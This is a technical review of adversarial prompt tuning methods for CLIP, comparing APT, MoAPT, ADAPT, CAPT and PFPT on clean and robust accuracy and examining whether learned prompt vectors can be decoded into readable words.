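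A context trained on many classes should be less likely to do such damage, because a change that helps hundreds of class names probably reflects something they share with other names. The small losses on ImageNet and the large ones on EuroSAT fit this idea, but TeCoA had already fitted the encoder to ImageNet with a template, so the best context for ImageNet may lie close to that template and disturb other names less. The number of classes also can't be the whole explanation, because OxfordPets, with 37 classes, loses less clean accuracy than SUN397, with 397.

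*Learning What Not to Learn* argues that learned contexts transfer poorly to new classes because they pick up shortcuts from attacked images of the base classes. In its two-dimensional simulation, the base classes differ along a meaningful axis and twice as much along a shortcut axis, and ordinary adversarial prompt tuning relies mostly on the shortcut. The simulation then reverses the shortcut for the new classes, and robust accuracy falls to 0%. This shows how such a failure could happen, but the simulation assumes the reversal.

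An experiment with real images gives some support. The researchers kept the hand-written template and used adversarial training on DTD's base classes to learn a matrix that extracts part of each image feature, then classified images using either the extracted part or the remainder. The extracted part had higher clean accuracy on base classes (37.3% versus 19.9%), but the remainder had higher clean accuracy on new classes (30.6% versus 22.5%). Robust accuracy followed the same pattern. Information that separates one group of textures under attack can thus be much less useful for another group. But with the whole feature, the template reached 34.3% on new classes, above the remainder's 30.6%, so the extracted part was not merely a harmful shortcut.

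The training settings don't seem to cause the gap in robust loss between base and new classes. The gap appeared at learning rates from 0.001 to 0.004 and with 50 to 200 passes over the data, although its size varied.

It is less clear whether the attacks used in training cause the poor transfer. CoOp's contexts, which are trained on clean images, also transfer poorly to new classes. Most of APT's drop on new classes is a drop in recognition, which could come from fitting the context to the base class names, with or without attacks. The base-to-new comparison doesn't include a context trained on clean images of the same base classes with the same robust encoder. Adding one would show how much the attacks contribute to the drop.

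Class-specific contexts can't be tested on new classes because a new class name has no learned vectors. Borrowing another class's vectors, or averaging all of them, would produce a valid prompt, but training never fitted those vectors to the new name. The linear layer has no weights for a new class either. Both methods could be tested on the ImageNet variants only because those contain no new classes. Adding a class to either method requires labelled images of it and further training.

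## Do several contexts or a different loss work better than one context?

Several contexts and a different loss each help a little, but in different settings. A mixture of up to eight shared contexts gives between one and two points more robust accuracy than APT's unified context when both train on all the data. A loss that ties the learned text to the hand-written template adds little on the classes used in training, but it recovers most of the accuracy that APT loses on new classes. Even then, the template usually does slightly better on new classes.

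### Several contexts, mixed separately for each image

MoAPT (Mixture of Adversarial Prompt Tuning) trains several contexts side by side. In *MoAPT*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue that a single learned text overfits because it can't align with all the different image features that attacks produce. ER-APT, from *Evolution-based Region Adversarial Prompt Learning for Robustness Enhancement in Vision-Language Models*, addresses a similar lack of variety by changing the training attacks instead. MoAPT first appeared in May 2025 as Adversarial Mixture Prompt Tuning, and its results below are from that version.

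With $K$ contexts, the frozen text encoder $g$ produces $K$ text vectors for every class. A router, which is a small network of two fully connected layers, takes the image's embedding and computes one weight per context. A softmax makes these weights add up to 1. The text vector for class $i$ is then the weighted average

$$w_i(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}a_k(x)\,g(v^k,[\text{CLASS}_i])$$

where $v^k$ is the $k$-th context and $a_k(x)$ its weight for image $x$. The weights are the same for all classes. The loss is APT's cross-entropy on attacked images, and training updates the contexts and the router together.

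Averaging the text vectors from several contexts can help even without a router. In the earlier example on a circle, text vectors at 20° and 80° failed under attack, and so did text vectors at 40° and 100°. Averaging the two vectors for each class gives 30° and 90°, which withstood the attack. A frozen text encoder may not produce those averages from any single context, so averaging several contexts can give classifiers that one context can't.

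Weighting the contexts equally still gives a linear classifier. The router can rotate the boundary between two classes from one image to the next. But its only input is the image's embedding, so it can't separate two images that an attacker has given the same embedding.

An attack that ignores the router would underestimate what an informed attacker can do. Zhao and colleagues assume an attacker who knows all the contexts, and their attack maximizes the full loss, including the router, so a change to the pixels alters both the image embedding and the mixture of texts. They don't compare this with an attack that holds the mixture weights fixed, so the router's effect on the attack is unknown. AutoAttack gives some reassurance because it includes Square Attack, which needs only the model's outputs. MoAPT's score is 4.7 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD-100, and Li and colleagues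 found a similar drop of 5.1 points for APT's unified context.

### More contexts or a longer one?

Zhao and colleagues compared several short contexts with one long context at equal parameter counts on five datasets. Two contexts of 16 vectors had 3.88 points higher robust accuracy and 4.56 points higher clean accuracy than one context of 32. Four such contexts had 4.34 points higher robust accuracy and 6.43 points higher clean accuracy than one context of 64. Going from two contexts to four added only 0.34 points of robust accuracy. They suggest that long contexts are harder to optimize and put more load on the text encoder. This is consistent with CLIP's limit of 77 tokens, since 64 learned vectors take up most of that space.

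Several contexts take more computation to train than one longer context with the same number of parameters. With four contexts, the text encoder must process four prompts per class at every training step. Lengthening a single context adds no computation, because CLIP pads every text to 77 tokens. MoAPT therefore uses eight contexts on most datasets but only three on ImageNet, SUN397 and StanfordCars, which have the most classes. After training, the user can store all the class vectors, which leaves only the router and the averaging to compute for each image.

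Gains are smaller on the main benchmark than in the five-dataset comparison. The experiments used the ViT-B/32 encoder with TeCoA weights at 4/255 and three-step PGD for training. The table gives average accuracy in percent over the eleven datasets.

| Training images | Type of context | APT: clean | APT: PGD-100 | APT: AutoAttack | MoAPT: clean | MoAPT: PGD-100 | MoAPT: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
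| 16 per class | unified | 51.1 | 20.3 | 15.7 | 51.8 | 20.9 | 16.5 |
| All | unified | 54.9 | 23.7 | 19.6 | 56.6 | 25.9 | 21.2 |
| All | class-specific | 59.4 | 27.1 | 22.5 | 58.4 | 27.3 | 22.7 |

With all the data, unified contexts gain 2.2 points under PGD-100, but 55% of that comes from EuroSAT, where APT's score of 24.5% is probably an error. The average gain falls to 1.1 points if EuroSAT is left out, or if APT's average is taken as the 24.8% that Li and colleagues originally reported. The AutoAttack gain of 1.6 points doesn't depend on the doubtful EuroSAT score, and is largest on EuroSAT, textures, flowers and cars, and close to zero on ImageNet.

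If a context of 32 or 64 vectors is about as good as one of 16, the five-dataset comparison should have shown gains of this size too. Either mixtures did unusually well on those five datasets, or the long contexts did worse than a 16-vector one. Using more contexts probably beats using a longer one, but by less than four points on a typical dataset.

Mixing barely helps class-specific contexts, which gain 0.3 points of robust accuracy and lose 1.0 point of clean accuracy. One class-specific context is also more robust than a mixture of unified ones. This suggests that the mixture mostly makes up for the limited flexibility of a unified context.

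The ablation on the number of contexts uses Caltech101 with 16 images per class.

| Contexts | Robust accuracy (PGD) | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.75 | 86.29 |
| 3 | 59.55 | 86.98 |
| 5 | 59.67 | 87.66 |
| 8 | 60.12 | 87.01 |
| 10 | 60.04 | 86.98 |

Three contexts provide most of the gain. Results with three to ten contexts differ by at most 14 of the 2,465 test images, too few to identify a best number. With eight contexts, weighting them equally gives 59.19% accuracy, and using the router instead adds 0.93 points, or 23 images.

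These gains are hard to reconcile with the main results, where the full method with unified contexts reaches only 57.69% on the same dataset with the same number of images. The paper describes the ablation as using class-specific contexts, but its single-context baseline has exactly the same scores as the unified one. If the other rows do use class-specific contexts, part of the gain comes from switching from unified to class-specific contexts.

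A theorem in the paper states that the router's weights give a lower expected error than equal weights. Its proof shifts weight towards the contexts with the lowest error on each attacked image, which does lower the weighted average of their errors. But finding those contexts requires the correct label, and a deployed router has only an embedding that the attacker has altered. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the router's weights will lower the error in practice.

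There is also no good evidence that mixing contexts helps with transfer. Zhao and colleagues trained unified contexts on Caltech101 and tested them on nine other datasets. MoAPT averaged 18.4% clean and 4.9% robust accuracy, compared with 14.8% and 3.4% for APT. Both methods did worse than hand-written templates, which average 27.4% and 6.7% on the same nine datasets. EuroSAT accounts for 71% of MoAPT's robust gain over APT. On that dataset, MoAPT scores 11.4% on clean images, 10.7% under PGD and 10.6% under AutoAttack. A model that put nearly every image into one of EuroSAT's ten classes would have similar scores, and no attack could lower them much.

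### ADAPT's decoy contexts

ADAPT (Adversarial Disentangled Prompt Tuning) also trains several contexts but keeps only one. It is designed to reduce APT's drop on new classes, which *Learning What Not to Learn* attributes to pseudo-robust features. These are patterns in the image embeddings that separate attacked images of the training classes but don't help with other classes. The paper calls features robust if they also separate attacked images of new classes.

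Nothing in the training data distinguishes the two, since both lower the loss on the training classes. ADAPT therefore uses the template's text vectors as a reference. It trains decoy contexts to classify the attacked images while staying away from the template, in the hope that they will pick up the pseudo-robust features, and pushes the context it keeps (the target) away from them. One training step works as follows:

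1. PGD attacks the batch using the target context, as in APT.
2. ADAPT picks one of two decoys at random. It updates this decoy to classify the attacked images and to lower the cosine similarity between its text vectors and the template's.
3. It then updates the target on the same attacked images, holding the decoy fixed.

Let $w_i$, $h_i$ and $d_i$ be the text vectors of the target, the template and the decoy for class $i$, and write a bar for the average over classes. The target's loss is

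$$L_{\text{target}}=L_{\text{CE}}+\beta\,\|w-h\|_1+\lambda\cos^2(\bar w,\bar d)$$

with $\beta=30$ and $\lambda=0.05$. The first term is APT's cross-entropy. The second, the template term, adds up the absolute differences between the target's text vectors and the template's. The third, the orthogonality term, is zero when the average text vectors of target and decoy are at right angles. After training, ADAPT discards the decoys, so the deployed model is as fast as with APT.

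The orthogonality term compares only the target's average text vector with the decoy's, but the boundary between two classes depends on the difference between their text vectors. Suppose the target's vectors for "cat" and "dog" are $(0.8,0.6,0)$ and $(0.8,-0.6,0)$, and the decoy's are $(0,0.6,0.8)$ and $(0,-0.6,0.8)$. The averages, $(0.8,0,0)$ and $(0,0,0.8)$, are at right angles, so the term is zero. But "cat" minus "dog" is $(0,1.2,0)$ in both cases, so the target and decoy have the same boundary and use the same feature. The term can therefore help only indirectly, through the way a shared context moves all the text vectors together.

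### What the theorem assumes and proves

The theoretical analysis splits every image feature into two orthogonal parts, $e=s+u$, where $s$ carries the meaning and $u$ the shortcut. It assumes that $u$ has length at most $B$ and that the template's text vectors have no shortcut component. It also assumes that the template, using $s$ alone, scores the correct class at least $\gamma$ above every other class for at least a share $1-\zeta$ of images from new classes, attacked or not.

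Let $a$ be the largest distance between a target text vector and the template's vector for the same class, and $b$ the length of the largest shortcut component in any target text vector. The theorem states that if

$$\gamma>2a+2Bb$$

the target classifies all those images correctly, whatever their shortcut part, so its error on new classes is at most $\zeta$. The proof bounds the two parts separately. Moving two text vectors by at most $a$ each lowers the score difference from $s$ by at most $2a$, and the shortcut part can lower it by at most $2Bb$.

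The condition is stricter than necessary. The template's vectors have no shortcut component, so the template gives the whole feature $e$ the same scores as $s$, with a lead of at least $\gamma$. Because $e$ has length 1, moving two text vectors by at most $a$ each reduces this lead by at most $2a$. So $\gamma>2a$ is enough, and the condition doesn't need the term with $b$, the only one that relates to the decoys.

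The template has $a=0$, so it always meets the condition. The theorem explains why a context close to the template keeps the template's robustness on new classes, if the template has any. It gives no reason to expect ADAPT to beat the template or to need decoys. The paper describes the split as an abstraction, not an exact claim about CLIP's features, though its experiment on textures somewhat supports the idea.

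### Results on new classes

The text-only version of ADAPT reportedly beats APT on new classes by 7.06 clean and 6.35 robust points at 1/255, and by 8.85 and 4.69 points at 4/255. The next table gives results for this version on several encoders, with training on 16 images per class and testing with PGD-100. Each cell shows clean and then robust accuracy in percent, or the difference in points. The first two rows average over eleven datasets, and the others leave out ImageNet.

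| Encoder | Budget | Base classes: ADAPT | Base: change from APT | New classes: ADAPT | New: change from APT | New: change from template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, TeCoA | 1/255 | 72.8 / 57.9 | +1.4 / +2.6 | 51.0 / 38.0 | +7.1 / +6.4 | −4.5 / −3.6 |
| ViT-B/32, TeCoA | 4/255 | 60.0 / 27.5 | +1.4 / +0.1 | 39.0 / 15.7 | +8.9 / +4.7 | −3.2 / −0.5 |
| ViT-L/14, TeCoA | 4/255 | 76.3 / 61.2 | +0.3 / +1.3 | 50.3 / 38.0 | +5.6 / +5.5 | −3.8 / −2.0 |
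| ViT-B/32, FARE | 4/255 | 70.3 / 35.2 | +1.1 / −0.3 | 48.3 / 20.3 | +8.1 / +6.8 | −3.5 / −0.6 |
| ViT-B/32, OpenCLIP | 4/255 | 71.8 / 35.6 | +2.0 / +0.2 | 47.1 / 19.1 | +8.0 / +5.4 | not given |

OpenCLIP is a version of CLIP trained on a different collection of images. The paper mentions no adversarial training for it, but the weights were probably made robust first, since APT failed on ordinary encoders and 35% robust accuracy at 4/255 would be very surprising without such training.

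ADAPT improves on APT for new classes with every encoder, with little or no drop on the base classes. But the template has higher average clean and robust accuracy on new classes wherever the paper includes it. ADAPT's gains also vary widely by dataset. At 4/255, EuroSAT accounts for two-fifths of its robust gain over APT. On the new classes of Flowers102, ADAPT raises clean accuracy only from 19.7% to 24.2%, far below the template's 38.9%.

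Someone who knows which classes are new could use APT's context for the base classes and the template for the new ones. In the base-to-new test, this would beat ADAPT on new classes and nearly match it on base classes. ADAPT is more useful when the model has to choose between base and new classes for the same image, because all its text vectors come from one context. The base-to-new test doesn't cover that case.

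ADAPT improves little on APT when training already covers all of ImageNet's classes. Contexts trained on ImageNet at 4/255 and applied to the ten other datasets reached 11.72% robust accuracy with ADAPT and 11.70% with APT. Clean accuracy was 32.4% with ADAPT and 31.5% with APT, both below the template's 33.0%.

### Which part of the loss does the work?

*Learning What Not to Learn* includes an ablation at 4/255 over all eleven datasets. The table gives clean and then robust accuracy in percent.

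| Version | Base classes | New classes |
|---|---|---|
| APT | 58.6 / 27.4 | 30.1 / 11.0 |
| ADAPT without the orthogonality term | 60.2 / 27.6 | 37.5 / 13.2 |
| ADAPT without the template term | 58.3 / 27.4 | 34.1 / 12.5 |
| ADAPT without the pool of decoys | 60.0 / 27.6 | 36.4 / 14.8 |
| Full ADAPT | 60.0 / 27.5 | 39.0 / 15.7 |

The decoys influence the target only through the orthogonality term. Without that term, ADAPT is APT with a penalty for moving away from the template. The penalty provides 7.4 of the 8.9 points gained in clean accuracy on new classes and 2.2 of the 4.7 points gained in robust accuracy, and the decoys seem to provide the rest.

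The row without the pool is ambiguous. If it refers to training with no decoys, the method is the same as in the row without the orthogonality term, and the difference of 1.6 robust points between them would be random variation. The decoys' apparent contribution of 2.5 points would then be hard to separate from noise. If it refers to using one decoy instead of two, which seems more likely, one decoy already provides most of the robust gain. The table has no error bars, so repeated runs with different random seeds would help.

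The template term adds little overhead to training, while the decoys add more. On ImageNet, memory use rises from 11.5 gigabytes with APT to 27.5 with ADAPT. On DTD, which has far fewer classes, it rises only from 2.4 to 2.8.

ADAPT also beats APT on new classes under AutoAttack. At 4/255, averaged over the ten datasets other than ImageNet, ADAPT gets about 13.8%, APT 9.4% and the template 14.5%. The ADAPT figure includes the same correction as in the previous section; the paper reports 12.6%. The paper has no AutoAttack results for base classes.

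It also tests an attack designed for ADAPT. The attack uses the decoys to pick the three wrong classes that seem easiest to confuse with the correct one, attacks the target context towards each, and keeps the most damaging result. Robust accuracy falls from 27.5% to 23.6% on base classes and from 15.7% to 13.7% on new ones, so ADAPT withstands the stronger attack fairly well. The experiment doesn't show whether the decoys help an attacker, because attacks aimed at particular wrong classes are often stronger than plain PGD, and it doesn't include a version that picks the three classes without the decoys.

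### Tuning the text alone or both sides

The same paper extends ADAPT to both encoders. This version, ADAPT-M, inserts two prompt vectors into each of the first nine Transformer blocks of the image encoder and computes matching text prompts from them, as FAP does. The table compares the methods on the ViT-B/32 encoder with TeCoA weights, again with 16 images per class and PGD-100.

| Method | Learned prompts | Base, 1/255 | New, 1/255 | Base, 4/255 | New, 4/255 |
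|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | none | 54.4 / 40.1 | 55.6 / 41.6 | 44.5 / 14.6 | 42.2 / 16.1 |
| ADAPT | text | 72.8 / 57.9 | 51.0 / 38.0 | 60.0 / 27.5 | 39.0 / 15.7 |
| FAP | both sides | 72.4 / 57.3 | 56.6 / 43.3 | 58.0 / 28.0 | 39.8 / 16.2 |
| ADAPT-M | both sides | 72.2 / 56.6 | 61.2 / 45.9 | 56.8 / 28.5 | 41.4 / 17.8 |

On base classes, tuning the image side brings no consistent benefit once the encoder is robust. With the larger ViT-L/14, text-only ADAPT reaches 61.2% robust accuracy on these classes, against 57.7% for ADAPT-M. On new classes, ADAPT-M is more accurate at both budgets, by 10.2 clean and 7.9 robust points at 1/255 and by 2.4 and 2.1 points at 4/255. It also beats the template at 1/255, which text-only ADAPT doesn't. This is probably because image prompts change the features themselves. But ADAPT-M also has more parameters, four decoys instead of two, and ten passes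 over the data instead of up to 200.

*Revisiting the Robust Generalization of Adversarial Prompt Tuning* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger advantage for two-sided tuning. Its method, CAPT (Consistency-guided Adversarial Prompt Tuning), learns 16 vectors per block on both sides and replaces APT's loss with three terms. The first is the cross-entropy on clean images. The other two use KL divergence to bring the tuned model's predictions for attacked images closer to predictions for clean images, which come from the tuned model in one term and from a frozen CLIP with no learned prompts in the other. The weight that balances these two terms is meant to reflect how reliable the frozen model is, but the formula as printed gives the frozen model more weight when its loss on the clean image is higher.

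On ImageNet at 4/255, with 16 images per class, CAPT reached 61.0% clean accuracy and 21.7% robust accuracy under PGD-100, compared with 40.8% and 12.2% for APT's unified context. *Learning What Not to Learn* found no similar gain for FAP, which, like CAPT, tunes both the image and text sides and has a consistency term. On what should be the same encoder, FAP reached 40.3% and 12.1%, and APT 41.1% and 12.0%. CAPT's longer prompts or its guidance from the frozen model might explain part of the difference, but a 20-point gain in clean accuracy is large, and the encoder's weights may have differed in some undisclosed way. CAPT's advantage is less clear at 1/255. In the CAPT paper's main table, it is more robust than APT's unified context on cars, food and aircraft but less robust on the other three datasets, ImageNet, Caltech101 and OxfordPets.

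CAPT uses a different loss from APT and also tunes two-sided prompts, so its lead could come from either change or both. An ablation on StanfordCars keeps the two-sided prompts and varies only the loss.

| Loss, with prompts on both sides | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy on attacked images (APT's loss) | 44.35 | 36.70 |
| Cross-entropy on clean images | 74.97 | 8.47 |
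| Clean cross-entropy and consistency with the tuned model | 73.88 | 33.24 |
| Clean cross-entropy and consistency with the frozen model | 75.69 | 29.44 |
| CAPT's full loss | 76.07 | 35.65 |

CAPT's loss gives nearly 32 points higher clean accuracy than APT's loss and only one point lower robust accuracy. Yang and colleagues don't state the budget for this test, and the scores for the full loss match neither of their main results on cars. Still, the large difference suggests that much of CAPT's advantage in clean accuracy comes from its loss rather than its image prompts. The loss doesn't require image prompts, so it could also train a text-only context, but Yang and colleagues don't report that combination.

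## Can the learned context be read, or replaced by ordinary words?

A learned context is a series of vectors, so it can't be read like a template. Researchers have tried to read contexts by replacing each vector with the nearest word in CLIP's vocabulary. The resulting words look unrelated to the images, and using them as the prompt keeps only about a tenth of the robustness that the vectors added. Searching for real words from the start recovers a little over a third of that robustness.

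### Decoding a vector by its nearest word

A context vector has the same number of dimensions as a word embedding, so it can be matched to the closest entry in CLIP's vocabulary. Li and colleagues (APT) and Zhang and colleagues (AdvPT) both did this using Euclidean (straight-line) distance, following CoOp. The table shows some of their results. The APT rows give the matches for the first five of sixteen vectors, in order. The AdvPT rows give the five words that Zhang and colleagues list for each dataset, apparently the closest matches among all 32 vectors.

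| Method | Dataset | Nearest words, with distances |
|---|---|---|
| APT | ImageNet | optimizing (1.30), dent (1.63), daisies (1.07), hashtags (1.06), ents (1.01) |
| APT | Food101 | yourselves (1.18), aux (0.91), ester (0.94), blocker (0.82), obe (1.26) |
| APT | DTD | vid (0.82), non-Latin characters (0.96), industries (0.67), lala (0.98), tice (0.97) |
| AdvPT | OxfordPets | stores (0.63), sun (0.64), amore (0.65), favorites (0.69), ama (0.70) |
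| AdvPT | Food101 | sii (1.62), activation (1.68), thereal (1.68), cst (1.69), pancreatic (1.88) |

Some entries are fragments because CLIP's vocabulary includes pieces of words. Contexts with a single vector are no easier to read. APT's single learned vector decodes to "wannabe" for flowers, "instyle" for pets, "fires" for cars and a pair of brackets for food.

Li and colleagues suggest that APT may have learned something beyond human vocabulary, since it defends against perturbations that people can't see. Zhang and colleagues write that the unintelligible words match the non-robust features in adversarial images, which are patterns that help a model recognise a class but can be changed by a small perturbation. Neither group tested its explanation. CoOp's contexts, learned from clean images, also decoded mostly to unrelated words, so unreadable words are not a sign of adversarial training.

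Li and colleagues also doubt the decoding itself, pointing out that there is no established distance threshold for judging when the nearest word is a faithful reading of a vector.

A rough calculation suggests that these distances are too large for the nearest words to show what the vectors mean. CoOp draws each number in its starting vectors at random, with a standard deviation of 0.02. A vector of 512 such numbers has a length of about $0.02\sqrt{512}\approx0.45$, and two unrelated vectors of that length are about 0.64 apart. If CLIP's word embeddings have similar lengths, "stores" at 0.63 is about as close to its vector as an arbitrary word would be to an untrained vector. Most of APT's distances are larger, with an average of 1.17 on ImageNet and a maximum of 2.21 on DTD, for "popefrancis".

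At large distances, the choice of word also depends on how one measures closeness. If the embedding of "dent" has length 0.45, a vector 1.63 away from it must have a length of at least 1.18, more than two and a half times as long. Suppose a learned vector in two dimensions is $(1.2, 0)$ and two words lie at $(0.5, 0.3)$ and $(0.3, 0)$. The first word is nearer, at a distance of 0.76 against 0.90, but the second points in the same direction as the learned vector. Euclidean distance would therefore select the first word, and cosine similarity the second.

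### Testing the decoded words as a prompt

In *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*, Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose three ways to check the words decoded from a language model's learned prompt vectors: measuring the distance between the vectors and the words, comparing the model's outputs with each, and comparing task performance with each. They note that decoded prompts usually look like gibberish and lose all the performance the vectors had gained.

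Zhou and colleagues ran the third check on APT incidentally, while comparing it with their own method. Because their method uses real words, they converted APT's vectors to the nearest words before testing them. The rows labelled "APT" in their paper therefore show results for decoded prompts, not for APT as Li and colleagues designed it.

With 16 images per class at a budget of 4/255, the decoded prompts average 11.2% robust accuracy, compared with 10.1% for templates in the same experiments. The original vectors raised robust accuracy from 10.3% to 20.2%, so decoding keeps about 12% of the gain, and about 8% at 1/255. For clean accuracy, it keeps 8% of the gain at 4/255 and 4% at 1/255. These shares combine results from two papers and are approximate, but the loss is too large for differences between training runs to explain.

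If the words perform poorly, they are a bad substitute for the vectors. Even if they perform well, their dictionary meanings may not explain what the vectors do. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) showed in *Prompt Waywardness* how weak the link between meaning and function can be. They trained continuous prompts for GPT-2, a language model, on five text classification tasks, with a penalty for moving away from a chosen text. The 62 chosen texts were instructions for other tasks or random sentences from a large text collection.

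Across the five tasks, the trained prompts usually decoded almost exactly to the chosen texts, while accuracy fell by about 2% or less on average. On news classification, for example, accuracy fell from 88.1% to 87.3%. A prompt that classifies news can thus decode to instructions for something else. The effect was stronger in larger models and weaker for very short prompts, where four vectors could not both solve the task and stay close to the text.

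These experiments used a language model, and CLIP's text encoder may behave differently. But they show that good solutions can lie close to many unrelated texts, so the words a context decodes to may depend largely on where training started.

A vector may contain readable information even when an attempt to decode it fails. In *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026) trained a language model on pairs of prompts and task descriptions to translate whole learned prompts into text. For a prompt that sorted sentences by musical instrument, the translator produced "piano, violin, guitar, flute, drum, harp, cello, banjo", which includes all five correct classes. On held-out classification tasks, it recovered 80% of the class names on average. When used as prompts, its translations kept an average of 32% of the learned prompts' performance.

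That information is spread across 20 vectors, and decoding them one at a time would miss it. APT's contexts may contain less of this information, because the prompt already includes the class name. A translator for CLIP would need to describe something subtler, such as how the context shifts the boundaries between classes.

### Searching for defence words

Parameter-Free Prompt Tuning (PFPT), the method that Zhou and colleagues developed, avoids decoding by working with vocabulary entries throughout. It keeps the template and adds a number of defence words, usually after the class name. The paper's main plots use 16 of them. The search starts from random entries in the vocabulary and works as follows:

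1. PGD attacks the training images using the template with its current defence words. The attack settings are the same as APT's.
2. For each position, the search ranks the whole vocabulary by how much each word should help to classify the attacked images, and keeps the best $L$ words.
3. It combines words of equal rank, so the top word from every position forms one candidate, the second-best words form another, and so on.
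4. It tests these $L$ candidates and keeps the one with the lowest total score.

Testing every vocabulary entry in step 2 directly would take 49,408 trials per position. The gradient gives a shortcut. If $E_c$ is the embedding of the current word and $E_u$ that of a possible replacement, the swap changes the loss by approximately

$$(E_u-E_c)\cdot\nabla L$$

where $\nabla L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at that position. One backward pass therefore ranks all the words. (As printed, the paper's formula has the opposite sign and would favour words that make the correct class less likely, which is presumably a misprint.)

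The total score in step 4 has two parts:

$$S=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_1\,\|\,q_2)+\lambda(1-A)$$

Here $A$ is the accuracy on attacked images, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The first term compares the model's predictions on clean images when the prompt includes the defence words ($q_1$) and when it omits them ($q_2$). Zhou and colleagues include this term to preserve the meaning of the original prompt, but it penalises any departure from the template's predictions, including a large improvement. Staying close to the template is a doubtful goal on a dataset such as FGVCAircraft, where the model correctly classifies only 7% of clean images with it.

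The search also covers very little of the available space, since sixteen positions allow about $10^{75}$ sequences of vocabulary entries and each round tests only $L$ of them. The ranking for each position assumes that the other words stay the same, but step 3 changes all of them at once, so words that help individually may not help together.

*Mutual-modality Adversarial Attack with Semantic Perturbation* (2023) updated prompt words against attacked images before PFPT did. It alternates between training a network that generates perturbations and replacing words in CLIP's prompt so that CLIP recognises the attacked images again. For each position, it picks the word that most raises the probability of the correct class compared with leaving the position masked. It changes the prompt to train a better attack, while PFPT keeps the words as a defence.

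Zhou and colleagues don't list a complete set of final words for any dataset. Their diagrams show candidates such as "law", "jack", "wood", "pint", "nike" and "miso". They call the words human-readable but acknowledge that the words don't form a coherent sentence and that each dataset needs its own set.

### How defence words compare with vectors

Zhou and colleagues used the same kind of TeCoA encoder and the same PGD-100 test as Li and colleagues. The table adds the original APT results for unified contexts. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy, as percentages averaged over the eleven datasets.

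| Budget | Images per class | Template | APT decoded to words | PFPT | APT with its vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 1 | 44.9 / 31.9 | 46.5 / 33.1 | 49.4 / 37.5 | 51.3 / 35.1 |
| 1/255 | 4 | 44.9 / 31.9 | 45.9 / 32.8 | 49.3 / 36.8 | 58.2 / 40.8 |
| 1/255 | 16 | 44.9 / 31.9 | 45.7 / 33.2 | 50.2 / 38.0 | 66.5 / 49.0 |
| 4/255 | 1 | 32.8 / 10.1 | 33.7 / 10.7 | 36.4 / 12.6 | 33.1 / 11.4 |
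| 4/255 | 4 | 32.8 / 10.1 | 34.7 / 10.7 | 37.8 / 13.3 | 41.8 / 15.2 |
| 4/255 | 16 | 32.8 / 10.1 | 34.3 / 11.2 | 37.6 / 13.8 | 51.1 / 20.2 |

PFPT beats the template and the decoded contexts in every row, but APT's own vectors (last column) are far ahead of PFPT with four or more images per class. The conversion to words is therefore the more likely cause of the weak results that led Zhou and colleagues to conclude that PFPT outperforms APT. They attribute those results to APT's need for more training data.

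With one image per class, however, PFPT is more robust than APT at both budgets, probably because restricting the prompt to real words and keeping it close to the template prevents overfitting. The same restrictions may explain why PFPT gains little from more images. Going from 1 to 100 images per class raises its robust accuracy at 4/255 by only 1.7 points, to 14.2%.

PFPT's gain in robustness comes from training on attacked images. Zhou and colleagues compared its defence words with a prompt trained on clean images, using 16 images per class at 4/255. Averaged over the eleven datasets, the defence words have 4.4 points more robust accuracy and 1.9 points less clean accuracy. The prompt trained on clean images must therefore have about 9.4% robust accuracy, slightly below the template's. The paper reports no AutoAttack results, so part of PFPT's gain could disappear under a stronger attack.

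To test transfer, Zhou and colleagues searched for words with 16 ImageNet images per class at 4/255, then applied the words unchanged to other data. The table again gives clean and robust accuracy in percent.

| Test data | Template | APT decoded to words | PFPT | APT with its vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 39.7 / 10.2 | 40.8 / 10.9 | 44.9 / 14.8 | 40.8 / 12.3 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 32.7 / 7.5 | 32.4 / 8.5 | 34.5 / 9.6 | 33.2 / 9.0 |
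| ImageNet-Sketch | 17.4 / 7.2 | 17.6 / 7.4 | 18.9 / 8.0 | 18.4 / 8.0 |
| ImageNet-R | 21.5 / 5.8 | 22.0 / 6.2 | 22.3 / 6.5 | 22.7 / 7.0 |
| Ten other datasets | 32.3 / 10.3 | 31.1 / 11.3 | 33.6 / 12.0 | 32.5 / 12.1 |

Words and vectors transfer about equally well to datasets other than ImageNet. (In the last row, APT used one vector trained on 100 images per class.) PFPT's lead on ImageNet is surprising because a continuous vector can copy the embedding of any word, so APT should be able to find prompts at least as good as PFPT's. Li and colleagues' unified contexts reached only about 12.2% robust accuracy on ImageNet, both with sixteen vectors and 16 images per class and with one vector and 100 images per class. Either APT's training misses better solutions there, or the two experiments differ in some undisclosed way. PFPT's ImageNet result needs independent replication before it can count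 as evidence that words can beat vectors.

### When plain text is useful

PFPT's practical advantage is that anyone can type its words into a system that accepts only text, such as an online service that compares uploaded images with written labels. APT's vectors require access to the layer after the word embeddings. If a service accepts ready-made class vectors, though, a user can compute them elsewhere with APT, without real words. Zhou and colleagues emphasise that PFPT has no parameters to store, but this saves little because APT's sixteen shared vectors take up only 32 kilobytes.

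The search still requires gradients from both encoders, so it has to run on a copy of the model. The service's image encoder would also have to be robust already, because all of PFPT's results come from TeCoA weights. Words can be entered into other versions of CLIP, while vectors trained for ViT-B/32 are too short for the ViT-L/14 text encoder. Zhou and colleagues didn't test whether their defence words help a different encoder.

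### Do odd words carry meaning?

PFPT's results weaken the suggestion that robustness requires something beyond human vocabulary. With 16 images per class, its words provide about 37% of the gain in robustness that APT's vectors provide at 4/255, and 36% at 1/255. The rest may require vectors that match no word, or a better search might find words that provide more of it.

The words may work for reasons unrelated to their ordinary meanings. PFPT selects a word for its effect on the loss, so it can choose any word that moves the class vectors usefully, even one unrelated to the images. The same can happen with prompts for language models. Patel and colleagues used RLPrompt, an existing method that searches for prompts made of real words, and obtained 81% accuracy on film reviews with "Role Owner Media Widget profoundly". When they rewarded more natural wording, the prompt became "Buffer Response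 Pattern Cache absolutely", which made no more sense, and accuracy fell to 71%.

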